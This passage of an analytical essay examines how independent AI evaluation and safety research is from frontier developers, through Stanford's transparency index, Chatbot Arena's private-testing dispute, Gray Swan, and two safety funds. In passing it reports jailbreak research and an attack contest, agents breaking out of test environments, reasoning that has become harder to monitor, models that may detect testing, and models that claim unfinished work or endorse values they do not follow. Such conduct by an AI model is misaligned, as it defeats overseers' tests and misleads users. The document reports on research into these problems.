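Stanford's team relied on developers least in 2023, when it could score them from public documents without their consent. It relied on them most in 2024, when it scored only companies that submitted reports, so five of the 19 it contacted avoided a score by not submitting one. In 2025 the share of contacted companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The team could again search for information itself that year, and two of the companies it scored this way, xAI and Midjourney, got the lowest marks.

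This partly supports the explanation. Microsoft wrote a report in 2024 but declined in 2025. Apple and Nvidia also declined, and none of the three received a score. A company can therefore still sometimes avoid being scored by refusing to take part. Losing cooperation also makes the index less informative. For 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports earned a point. The team had a reason to want companies' goodwill anyway, since *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) aimed to encourage disclosure as well as measure it.

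The index has another advantage over most research because it counts a refusal to answer as a result. When Anthropic replied on 27 indicators that the information was proprietary, the team could record the information as undisclosed. The academics working with Meta, by contrast, had to do without part of their study when the company withheld data about who follows whom.

Stanford's team can score companies without special access to their models only because the index measures what companies disclose. In 2025, four of the 13 companies tested their main model for risks before release and published the results when they released it, but only IBM published enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The team could give the other three a point for publishing without being able to check their results. A group that wants to know whether a model will help someone build a weapon has to test the model,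 and may need access that only the developer can give.

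## Chatbot Arena and Gray Swan, university projects that became companies

Stanford's transparency index has stayed inside a university, but other academics who evaluate AI models have turned their projects into companies, as encouraged in the Triple Helix model. According to field theory, however, an institution can lose its identity. Etzkowitz gives the example of a start-up that concentrates so much on research that it never reaches the market. A company that evaluates AI models runs the opposite risk of adapting so much to its customers that it stops publishing what they dislike.

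Chatbot Arena, which came out of the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by public vote. This is model evaluation rather than safety research in the narrow sense, because voters choose the answer they prefer, and that answer can be false or dangerous. Arena is still a useful case because it depends on developers much as a safety group does, and because a dispute in 2025 made its dealings with them public. Gray Swan, which grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to safety research because it sells tests of whether people can get a model to break its own rules.

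### How votes become scores

Arena opened in April 2023, according to Wikipedia's *Arena (AI platform)*. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena calls each contest a battle.

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face harder opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also serves to rank players in sports and online games. It gives each model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

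P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

Suppose model A wins 60 of its 100 battles against model B. The best-fitting strengths have a ratio of 60 to 40, so A is 1.5 times as strong as B. Arena reports strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a tenfold ratio is a difference of 400 points. A's lead is therefore 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points.

The method can also compare models that have never been paired in a battle. If B in turn wins 60% of its battles against model C, then A is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as strong as C and should beat it about 69% of the time.

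These inferences hold only if the battles fairly represent how each model performs. A developer that could enter several versions of a model and keep only the best result would break this assumption.

### From a research project to a $3.1 billion company

Developers could already do something like this when Arena was a university project. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running Arena, published a policy that let developers test unreleased models under code names. A model stayed up until it had enough votes for a stable rating or the developer withdrew it. The developer then learned the rating privately and received a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Visitors got to try new models early. OpenAI tested GPT-5 this way under the name "summit", and the Chinese company DeepSeek tested prototypes months before its R1 model became famous in the West.

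Chatbot Arena became a company in 2025, with Berkeley professor Ion Stoica as one of its co-founders. That September, it began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed analyses of models' performance based on its visitors' feedback, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, when its annualised revenue was $30 million, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). By June that revenue had reached $100 million, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that round. Both have also invested in frontier developers, Lightspeed in Anthropic and Khosla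 in OpenAI.

Because the terms changed when Arena became a company, it needs two sets of scores:

| Condition | University project, March 2024 | Company, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate core | Partly met: developers did not run the project, but could withdraw a privately tested model | Partly met: developers do not run the company, but some of them are its customers |
| Mixed support | Partly met: many developers supplied models, but only its maker could supply an unreleased one | Partly met: investors and other businesses also supply money, but the same limit on unreleased models applies |
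| Active third party | Not met: no outside body could enforce the ranking's rules | Not met: this has not changed |
| Joint work outside the core | Not met: private tests and the public ranking shared a team and a website | Not met: one company sells evaluations and publishes the ranking |
| Mutual need | Partly met: developers wanted votes and publicity, but could do without them | Met: the ranking is so prominent that a developer would lose by leaving it |

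The balance argument predicts weak independence in both periods, but slightly more after Arena began charging companies that it ranks. The predicted increase is odd because Arena would now lose a customer if it fell out with one of these companies, and the mutual need condition does not count that against Arena's independence. The condition is based on what the developer would lose, which is now a great deal.

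### Arena's criticism of Meta

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models. An experimental version of one of them, Maverick, had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena. Meta had customised that version to appeal to human voters, and released a different version to the public.

Arena publicly criticised Meta, saying that Meta's reading of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the answers, and added the public version of Maverick to the ranking.

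Arena published this unwelcome finding about a large developer, which is better evidence of independence than the Berkeley plant biologists had a chance to provide. However, Arena also had its own reputation to protect, because visitors would have had little reason to trust the ranking if they thought developers could enter one model and release another.

### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the trouble went well beyond Llama 4. Their data covered about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking, and most of the others were at universities. They disclosed this and explained that the study began when Arena seemed to be showing one of Cohere's models to visitors less often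 than rival models.

To find the private tests, the team collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded how the models identified themselves. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta. The team found one from Reka, a small start-up, and none from academic laboratories.

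A developer that tests 27 versions can publish the one with the highest score, but that score will tend to be too high. Each score depends partly on luck, because it varies with which visitors voted and what they asked, so choosing the highest favours versions that were lucky.

Singh and colleagues tested this on the real Arena by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without saying that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

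Their other main complaint was about data. Each battle can show a developer what people ask chatbots, which helps it train a model those people will like. A developer that hosts its own model receives every question Arena visitors ask the model, but a developer whose model another company hosts may have to ask Arena for a sample. Arena also showed some models far more often than others. The most-shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka's.

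| Source of the models | Estimated share of Arena's data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All proprietary models, including those of OpenAI and Google | 61.4% |
| 83 models with downloadable weights | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

To test how much Arena data helps, the team trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. The copy trained without Arena data beat a Meta model on 23.5% of 500 questions taken from Arena. The copy trained on 30% Arena data won on 42.7%, and the copy trained on 70% won on 49.9%. On a general knowledge test, the copy with the most Arena data did slightly worse than the copy with none. The training seems to have made the model better at Arena's kind of question without making it better overall.

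Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it had listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of proprietary models and almost 90% of open ones. That difference is fairly small, but the removals are a statistical problem either way because visitors' questions change over time. The score of a model removed in 2024 is based on older questions than the scores of its competitors.

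### Arena's reply

Stoica told TechCrunch that the study was full of "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis". Arena published a longer reply that disputed the study point by point but did not dispute its count of Meta's private versions.

Some of the disagreement was about which models count as open. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, which come with more than their weights. If models with downloadable weights are included, the paper's figures add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's.

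Arena was right that the identical copies' scores did not differ meaningfully, since they were 17 points apart and each had a margin of error of about 20 points. But this does not rebut the paper's argument, because a developer could exploit chance differences of this size by entering several copies and publishing the best score.

How much a developer could gain from testing multiple versions is uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently. A summary gives about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ from one another, which the team had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated that a developer testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain only about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

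Arena's estimate is plausible if luck is the only factor. With 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents, chance typically shifts a score by about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies of a model would score about 14 points too high on average. A 14-point lead means winning about 52% of battles instead of 50%.

But developers usually test versions that differ, and private testing helps them find the one that visitors like best. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues consider it a distortion, because a developer may be choosing the version that suits Arena's visitors rather than the one that works best elsewhere. The experience with Llama 4 supports their view, at least for that model. New votes do not correct this effect, because the chosen version really is better at winning votes.

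The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena had favoured large developers. Arena replied that anyone could test privately, that large laboratories make more models, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere itself. It also denied that its policy was "unstated", since the policy had been public for more than a year. Yet it promised in the same reply to state explicitly that developers may test several versions at once, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. If only some developers knew they could do this, the policy favoured them, even if nobody intended it to.

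### What changed afterwards

Arena adopted some of the critics' recommendations. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a later version of its rules, allows every developer to test several versions before release. Since June 2025 Arena has also kept a public list of retired models. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until another 2,000 votes came in. By April 2026 Arena also required developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested was the one they would release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the ranking and evaluates it again.

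The critics' first recommendation was that Arena publish every score, including those of versions a developer decides not to release. Arena refused, replying that it had always published results only for models available to the public. The critics also suggested a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time, but Arena promised only that everyone could test as many as its capacity allowed.

There are reasonable grounds for keeping these scores private. A developer might not submit an unfinished product if a poor result would become public, and the public cannot use a model that is never released. But the arrangement lets the developer decide which of its results people see. Arena therefore passes the third test of critical independence, which concerns publishing unwelcome findings, for released models but fails it for private ones.

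Arena allowed private testing and withdrawal in March 2024, while it was still a university project, and tightened its rules after it became a company. Leaving the university therefore cannot have caused the original problem. Singh and colleagues suspect that it built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large developers. This resembles the excessive agreement that Simmel thought a third party could prevent. Cohere and its academic partners partly filled that third-party role, though nobody had planned it. Cohere had data from its own models and a commercial reason to want Arena's faults exposed.

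It is too early to say how the paid service has affected Arena's independence. Singh and colleagues' data stop in April 2025, several months before the service began, so the data cannot show whether paying customers get better treatment.

The question has become more important for safety because Arena added an Alignment Index to its rankings in October 2026. The index measures whether models take actions the user did not request, attribute statements to the wrong source, or claim to have finished tasks they have not. In the first results, several OpenAI models were near the top, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. These results are weak evidence about Arena's independence, since investors in both developers have money in Arena. But if a developer could test many versions in private and release the one that scored best on such an index, it might choose the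 model that is best at hiding its mistakes from users.

### Gray Swan and its co-founder's other posts

Gray Swan's connection to a frontier developer is through one person, Zico Kolter, who heads the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon. His website also lists him as co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan, chief expert at the engineering company Bosch, and a member of OpenAI's board, where he chairs the safety and security committee.

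OpenAI (2024) appointed Kolter that August, citing his research on AI safety and on automated ways to test how well models withstand misuse. He told a newspaper at the time that bigger systems would need more automated safety assessment (The Bradford Era, 2024). This expertise makes him well qualified for his posts at his university, his company and OpenAI's committee, but it also means that a decision in one can affect his interests in another.

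OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee gained power after Kolter joined. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon's Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* described the committee as making recommendations. By November 2025 it had four members and could halt the release of a model it considered unsafe, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter said then that the committee's concerns ranged from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health.

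OpenAI had reorganised itself the month before. A nonprofit foundation now controls the company that builds and sells the models, and the committee belongs to the foundation's board. Kolter sits only on the foundation's board and attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, according to Longterm Wiki. This is presumably meant to separate safety decisions from profit decisions, but the foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so it has a financial interest in selling the models.

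In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, would join the board and the committee, which Kolter still chairs. The committee has authority over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The Foundation also credited a year of reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware with strengthening OpenAI's governance.

Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. In that role he will take no part in anything related to OpenAI or in evaluating any company's models. This strict rule has the drawback Etzkowitz warned of, since the government loses his help with the work he understands best.

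A similar question would arise if OpenAI hired Gray Swan to test a model, because Kolter has a financial interest in Gray Swan and heads the OpenAI committee that could stop the model's release. He could withdraw from the decision, but the committee would then have to decide without its chair, who may also be the member best able to judge the test results.

Taking OpenAI as the partner, and Gray Swan together with Kolter's university research as the group, the scores are:

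| Condition | What the terms show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate core | Carnegie Mellon employs Kolter, but he is also a director of the foundation that controls OpenAI | Partly met |
| Mixed support | This depends on how much of Gray Swan's income comes from OpenAI | Unknown |
| Active third party | Two state attorneys general have examined OpenAI's governance, but this gives them no role in what Gray Swan publishes | Partly met |
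| Joint work outside the core | Gray Swan is separate from the university, but Kolter has a post at both and at OpenAI | Partly met |
| Mutual need | This depends on what OpenAI would lose if it stopped working with the group | Unknown |

Because two conditions are unknown, the balance argument gives no useful prediction here. The published findings do not settle whether the research is independent either. In 2023, a year before Kolter joined OpenAI's board, he and colleagues, including his future Gray Swan co-founders Andy Zou and Matt Fredrikson, published an automated way to make chatbots ignore their safety training. It worked on OpenAI's models, among others. Researchers look for such weaknesses so that developers can fix them, but publishing them can also help people who want to misuse a model.

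Kolter's seat evidently did not stop the group from reporting that safeguards fail. In 2025, after he joined, Gray Swan researchers and others reported on a public contest in which participants attacked 22 AI agents and got nearly all of them to break their rules. But a result about so many systems does little harm to any one developer. A harder test would be a serious fault in an OpenAI model alone, found shortly before its release. It is unclear how the group would handle that, so this case is not enough to judge the balance argument.

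### Permanent, dual and alternating posts

Etzkowitz distinguishes three ways people move between universities, companies and government. Some move permanently, as Amar Bose did when he left MIT for his acoustics company, keeping only a minor post at the university. Others hold important positions in two places at once. Carl Djerassi was a chemistry professor at Stanford while directing research at the drug company Syntex, and he brought the company's laboratory with him from Mexico City to Palo Alto. Others alternate between sectors. William Perry went from business and a half-time professorship at Stanford to running the US Defense Department, then returned to the university full time.

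The people who evaluate AI models fit these categories quite well. Kevin Klyman's move from Stanford's transparency index to Google looks permanent so far. Kolter has a dual life, as does Stoica if he still teaches at Berkeley while Arena grows. Jasmine Wang alternated between a company and a government. She interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Christiano has both alternated and had a dual life. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded a nonprofit and worked for the government, and now holds both a government post and a seat on OpenAI's board.

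Etzkowitz lists these movements to show how ideas spread, and he thinks too little movement can hold a country back. He also acknowledges that in the 1950s the sociologist C. Wright Mills criticised the same "revolving door" for letting corporations dominate government and giving the military too much influence over industry.

The risk to critical independence depends on how a researcher moves between university and company. Someone who leaves the university for good has no conflict after the move, but may have avoided offending the future employer before it. Alternating between the two prolongs that problem, because a researcher who hopes to return to the company has a reason to stay on good terms with it throughout. Holding both posts at once creates the most direct conflict, but also the easiest for outsiders to see, because both employers are public knowledge.

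A dual post can also strengthen one part of a researcher's critical independence while weakening another. As chair of the committee, Kolter can learn things about unreleased models that no outside professor could. But directors normally have to keep a board's business confidential, so he may be unable to publish what he learns. As of September 2026, he had not commented publicly on a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and into outside computers, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). He may have been pressing OpenAI hard in private, but the public cannot tell from his silence whether he is an effective chair.

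### Whether safety researchers should leave the companies

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argues for taking a post inside an AI developer. He estimates a risk of about 15% of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the next three years, and does not think OpenAI or the industry is on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined because a developer can do a lot on its own by slowing down, improving its safeguards and sharing evidence of risk. He adds that his joining is not an endorsement, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify themselves. By that standard, his presence on the committee should not reassure anyone until it produces something outsiders can check.

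A month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped found modern AI, asked safety-minded staff at those companies to quit. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race, partly because it conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

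His more personal argument is about motivated reasoning. For years, he writes, he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. Someone in that state would sincerely report being free to speak, which is a problem for any study of independence that relies on interviews, including the Michigan State review of Berkeley. The argument also applies outside the companies, since a professor who depends on a developer for access has similar reasons to think well of that developer.

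Bengio also has an interest in the matter, because he is recruiting for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to its work. Researchers who joined him would no longer answer to shareholders, but they would depend on governments that might later want something in return.

Christiano and Bengio agree about how dangerous the situation is but differ over whether people inside a company can change what it does. A letter from October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gives evidence for both sides. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until it dismissed them the week before, addressed it to Kolter's committee and two other bodies. They describe work that outsiders could hardly have done. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning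 of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, and had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, during an inquiry into a security incident. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower development.

This supports Christiano's view that insiders see risks early and can press the company to act. But the three also write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives only their side, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press. If they are right about the effect on colleagues, the company discouraged criticism without having to forbid it, much as Ignacio Chapela's long wait for tenure could have discouraged other professors at Berkeley.

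Kolter and Christiano depend less on OpenAI than its employees do. They sit on the board that oversees the company, and neither relies on it for his whole career. Bengio's appeal to full-time employees of frontier companies therefore applies to them less directly, but his worry about motivated reasoning applies to anyone with a stake in the company's success.

Outside evaluators could avoid this choice if a developer gave them the access employees have without hiring them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access for outside safety researchers in 2026. But the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

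## The Alignment Project, where a government institute hands out company money

A developer can also pay for outside research without picking the researchers. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend. Governments, charities and companies contribute to the fund, and OpenAI's share is $7.5 million, but researchers apply to the institute and not to the companies. Of all the cases, this one comes closest to the three-sided arrangement that the Triple Helix model recommends.

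### Who pays and who receives

The fund began with £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Britain and Canada, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and several private funders joined in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the new total at £27 million.

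Only a few contributors' shares are public. OpenAI's $7.5 million was worth about £5.6 million, a fifth of the total. AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, committed $1 million, and four Canadian projects will each receive up to $165,000 a year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). If the AWS credits count towards the total, OpenAI and Amazon together supply up to 39% of it. The announcements give no figures for Anthropic or Microsoft, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the fund comes from AI developers.

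The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and awarded 60 grants, which average about £450,000. At least four went to universities, though the institute's announcement does not give the total. Economists at Yale and MIT share one, and Stanford researchers have three, two of which appear in Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Nonprofit organisations and research institutes also received grants.

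The money passes through several organisations. CIFAR pays the Canadian researchers through its own programme, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute where two of them are fellows. Britain's science department funds five researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Germany. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's contribution, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

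### From the call to a grant

UK AISI set the research agenda. Its *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Applicants could propose anything that addressed either problem. UK AISI suggested looking for ideas in lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research, but said it had deliberately concentrated on areas that the AI safety community underrates.

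Seven outside advisers, including Yoshua Bengio, guide the fund's research focus. One of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, and another is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Developers therefore have some ways to influence the agenda, though no developer has a formal role in writing it.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) describes how the institute chose among the applications:

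1. Applicants sent a short outline. Institute researchers, called research sponsors, judged whether it was relevant, feasible, new and useful, and whether the team could deliver it.
2. The 101 shortlisted applicants each spent a few weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor.
3. A separate panel assessed the full proposals. Sponsors could not sit on it, because they might have favoured proposals they had helped to write.
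4. A selection board made the final decisions.

Contributors could also influence which projects are funded. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria. The guidance does not explain how much these scores count, or whether a company could keep its own money out of a project it disliked. Even if it could, another funder might pay for the project.

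OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection and only lets the institute fund more of the proposals that had already passed review. This is plausible for the first round, because the institute had planned to make its decisions by November 2025, three months before OpenAI announced its contribution. A developer that joined before a call opened would have more opportunity to influence the selection.

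Once a project starts, the funders normally pay each month for work already done, if the team has met its reporting requirements. The team typically has a monthly call with its research sponsor. If the team cannot finish the project, the funders may stop paying or ask for some of the money back. The team owns what it develops, but the Alignment Project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, presumably including the companies that contribute.

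The Alignment Project's general rules do not rule out a funder veto over publication, whereas Meta publicly ruled one out before its 2020 election studies began. Grantees have to send the institute a final report on their findings, but the guidance does not require them to publish anything. When an applicant asked whether papers would need approval, UK AISI answered that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money, and advised applicants to "clarify any requirements with the funder before disseminating results". Restrictions seem most likely for start-ups, which can receive venture capital through the fund instead of a grant. The agreements that universities signed may well protect publication.

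Grantees can get computing credits from AWS and credits to use commercial models. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would also supply computing. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* advertises the institute's "priority access to top models" to job applicants, but does not offer grantees a share of that access.

### The scores and the prediction

In these scores, the partner is the group of developers that contribute to the fund, and the research group is a university team with a first-round grant.

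| Condition | What the terms show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate core | Developers do not employ the team or run its project, but each funder may score applications by its own criteria | Partly met |
| Mixed support | Governments and charities also pay, and a theoretical project needs nothing from inside a developer | Met for theory, partly met for work that needs a developer's model |
| Active third party | The institute supplies money, and its job is to find serious risks from AI | Met |
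| Joint work outside the core | Each project has its own agreement with the university, and the published rules do not restrict the team's other research | Met |
| Mutual need | Developers say they want outside ideas, but none would lose much if one team left | Partly met |

Berkeley's department did not get a full score for a separate core because two Novartis executives sat on its funding committee. The same standard should apply to the Alignment Project, whose rules let companies score proposals. A more lenient scorer would count the separate core as met, since OpenAI says it took no part in the selection.

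This case scores better than any earlier one, so the balance argument predicts that these teams will be more independent than the Berkeley plant biologists, the academics who worked with Meta, or the people who rank and test models. They should do best at carrying on after a dispute, because they have several funders and separate contracts, and should also do well at getting evidence, because they have a third party. They should have more trouble choosing questions and publishing, because they only partly have a separate core.

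### What the first grantees have studied and found

Much of the funded work is theoretical. The economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and what they should remember or forget. Two Stanford physicists want to make it easier to predict what a model will be like after training. Another Stanford project will describe mathematically how training can produce a dangerous model.

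None of these projects investigates a particular company. This may be because the institute asked for ways to reduce risk, and a new method usually helps developers more than it embarrasses them. The rules do allow research into new threats. The ELLIS team, for instance, is studying whether models can tell when somebody is testing them. If models can, developers' own safety tests are less reassuring, and every developer might dislike that result.

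Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, also has a grant, to develop an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Bengio advises the fund, which is an obvious conflict of interest. The institute says it takes conflicts into account from the first stage, but it does not explain how in its guidance. There is no sign that Bengio took part in the decision. The grant shows that a fund that includes OpenAI's money can support one of the industry's critics. His appeal to safety staff to quit the frontier companies came eight months after the institute announced the grant, but it was not a finding from the funded research, so it is only a slight test of the fund's tolerance for criticism.

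*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reporting an unwelcome finding. Most of the team is at Arcadia Impact, which is not a university. The paper examines a method that researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI have studied. Partway through training, the developer trains the model on many documents about the values it should have, hoping that these values will guide it in situations its later training does not cover.

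In the main experiment, models chose which crew would get each trading voyage. The team first trained some models on documents about a charter that assigns work by fairness and ignores price. It then trained them on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show whether to choose by fairness or price. When the team later tested a model on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

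Baines and colleagues then repeated the training after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as the first model did, so a developer that relied on talking to it would have missed the problem.

The method also worked poorly for rules that the later examples did not illustrate. In one model it raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%, and in another only from 26% to 37%. The team concludes that there is too little public evidence to be confident that the method can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

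This criticism is useful but probably does the companies little harm. It concerns a method rather than a product, and OpenAI's own researchers had reported in March 2026 that the method's effects tend to disappear after later training. The experiments were also fairly simple, and the team ran most of them only once because of the cost.

The paper is more revealing about access. Baines and colleagues used models that anyone can download and based their version of the method on public descriptions. They expect that developers have better versions unknown to the team, and say that more openness from the companies would help settle whether the results apply to them. The balance argument predicted that an active third party would help a team get evidence. The institute helped pay for the work, but the team still did not know how developers use the method. The condition now looks mistaken in treating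 a third party that supplies money the same as one that supplies evidence.

Most of the prediction is untested because the fund is so new. The institute recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months, so many teams have probably not finished. It is unclear whether a team that upset a contributor could get another grant. In February 2026 the institute planned to open a second round that summer. It later said in a notice, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Until there is another round, nobody can compare how teams that criticised a developer fare with how other teams do.

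### The AI Safety Fund

Developers had already tried paying for research through an intermediary. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they had founded. With several charities and the investor Jaan Tallinn, they committed more than $10 million. According to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, would administer the money with advice from a committee of outside experts, AI company experts and people with grant-making experience.

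| Period | Who ran the fund | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to June 2025 | Meridian Institute | $4 million to 12 recipients |
| Since June 2025 | Frontier Model Forum | More than $5.2 million to 11 recipients |

Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The fund no longer has an independent intermediary. The Forum is a nonprofit that sits between the companies and the researchers, but all six board members listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) are executives at Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI.

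The change came during the second round. Meridian was in charge when the fund invited proposals in late 2024, but the Forum awarded the grants in November 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the 11 projects, four of them at universities, came through "a rigorous review process" but does not say who reviewed them.

The active third party condition was at best partly met under Meridian, which controlled the money but had no particular reason to want bad news published. It is not met now. The balance argument therefore predicts that the fund's grantees will be less independent than the Alignment Project's.

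The published terms only partly support this. The AI Safety Fund was stricter about what people could study. It would pay only for research on models that companies had already released, so a team could not use the fund's money to warn about a model before release, when a warning would be most useful. But the fund made a clearer promise about publication. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* said that the results would be publicly available on its website, whereas the Alignment Project left publication to be settled for each project.

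The fund has also supported research that could embarrass its sponsors. It paid the nonprofit SecureBio to build a 322-question test that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments. A high score would raise concerns about any sponsor's model. The Forum presents the test as one of the fund's achievements, and SecureBio received another grant in the second round. This suggests that a group can keep getting funded after building such a test, even when the companies' own association chooses the grantees. However, the test applies to every developer's models, and companies can use it to check their own. Executives would find it harder to welcome a report that their company had released a dangerous model against advice.

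Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, has written about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help with bacterial weapons. It has not yet released them, because somebody first has to check whether publication would spread dangerous information. That is a good reason for delay, but a sponsor that disliked the results could also use it as an excuse. The Forum's report does not say who does the check, and developers would be a poor choice.

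### Whether the government is neutral

The Alignment Project's high score depends on treating the institute as a third party that wants bad news to come out. The British government may be less dispassionate than Simmel's third party, for two reasons.

First, the UK government wants AI to succeed in Britain. When it launched the fund, it said that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adopting AI, a lack of trust, and would maintain "Britain's competitive edge". When OpenAI and Microsoft joined, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made a similar argument about trust in the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). That announcement also mentioned faster medical scans and new jobs, and described Britain as home to world-leading AI companies.

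A government that thinks this way has a good reason to want faults found, because people will not trust systems that keep failing. It has less reason to want them published, especially before anyone has fixed them. Reassuring findings would serve its economic aims better than alarming ones.

The second reason is that the institute needs the developers. It is a research organisation, not a regulator, and it has to study the companies' models to do its work. It also recruits from them, and advertises that its staff include senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If a grantee published something damaging to a developer, that company could be slower to give the institute access to its next model, even if it took no action against the grantee. The institute might then become more cautious about what it funds. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard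 for outsiders to detect.

The institute's main safeguard is its selection process, which uses a panel that excludes the research sponsors and a board that makes the decisions. This protects applicants from favouritism by individual staff. It does much less to protect a team that already has a grant and wants to publish something awkward for a contributor, because the guidance doesn't commit the institute to defending that team.

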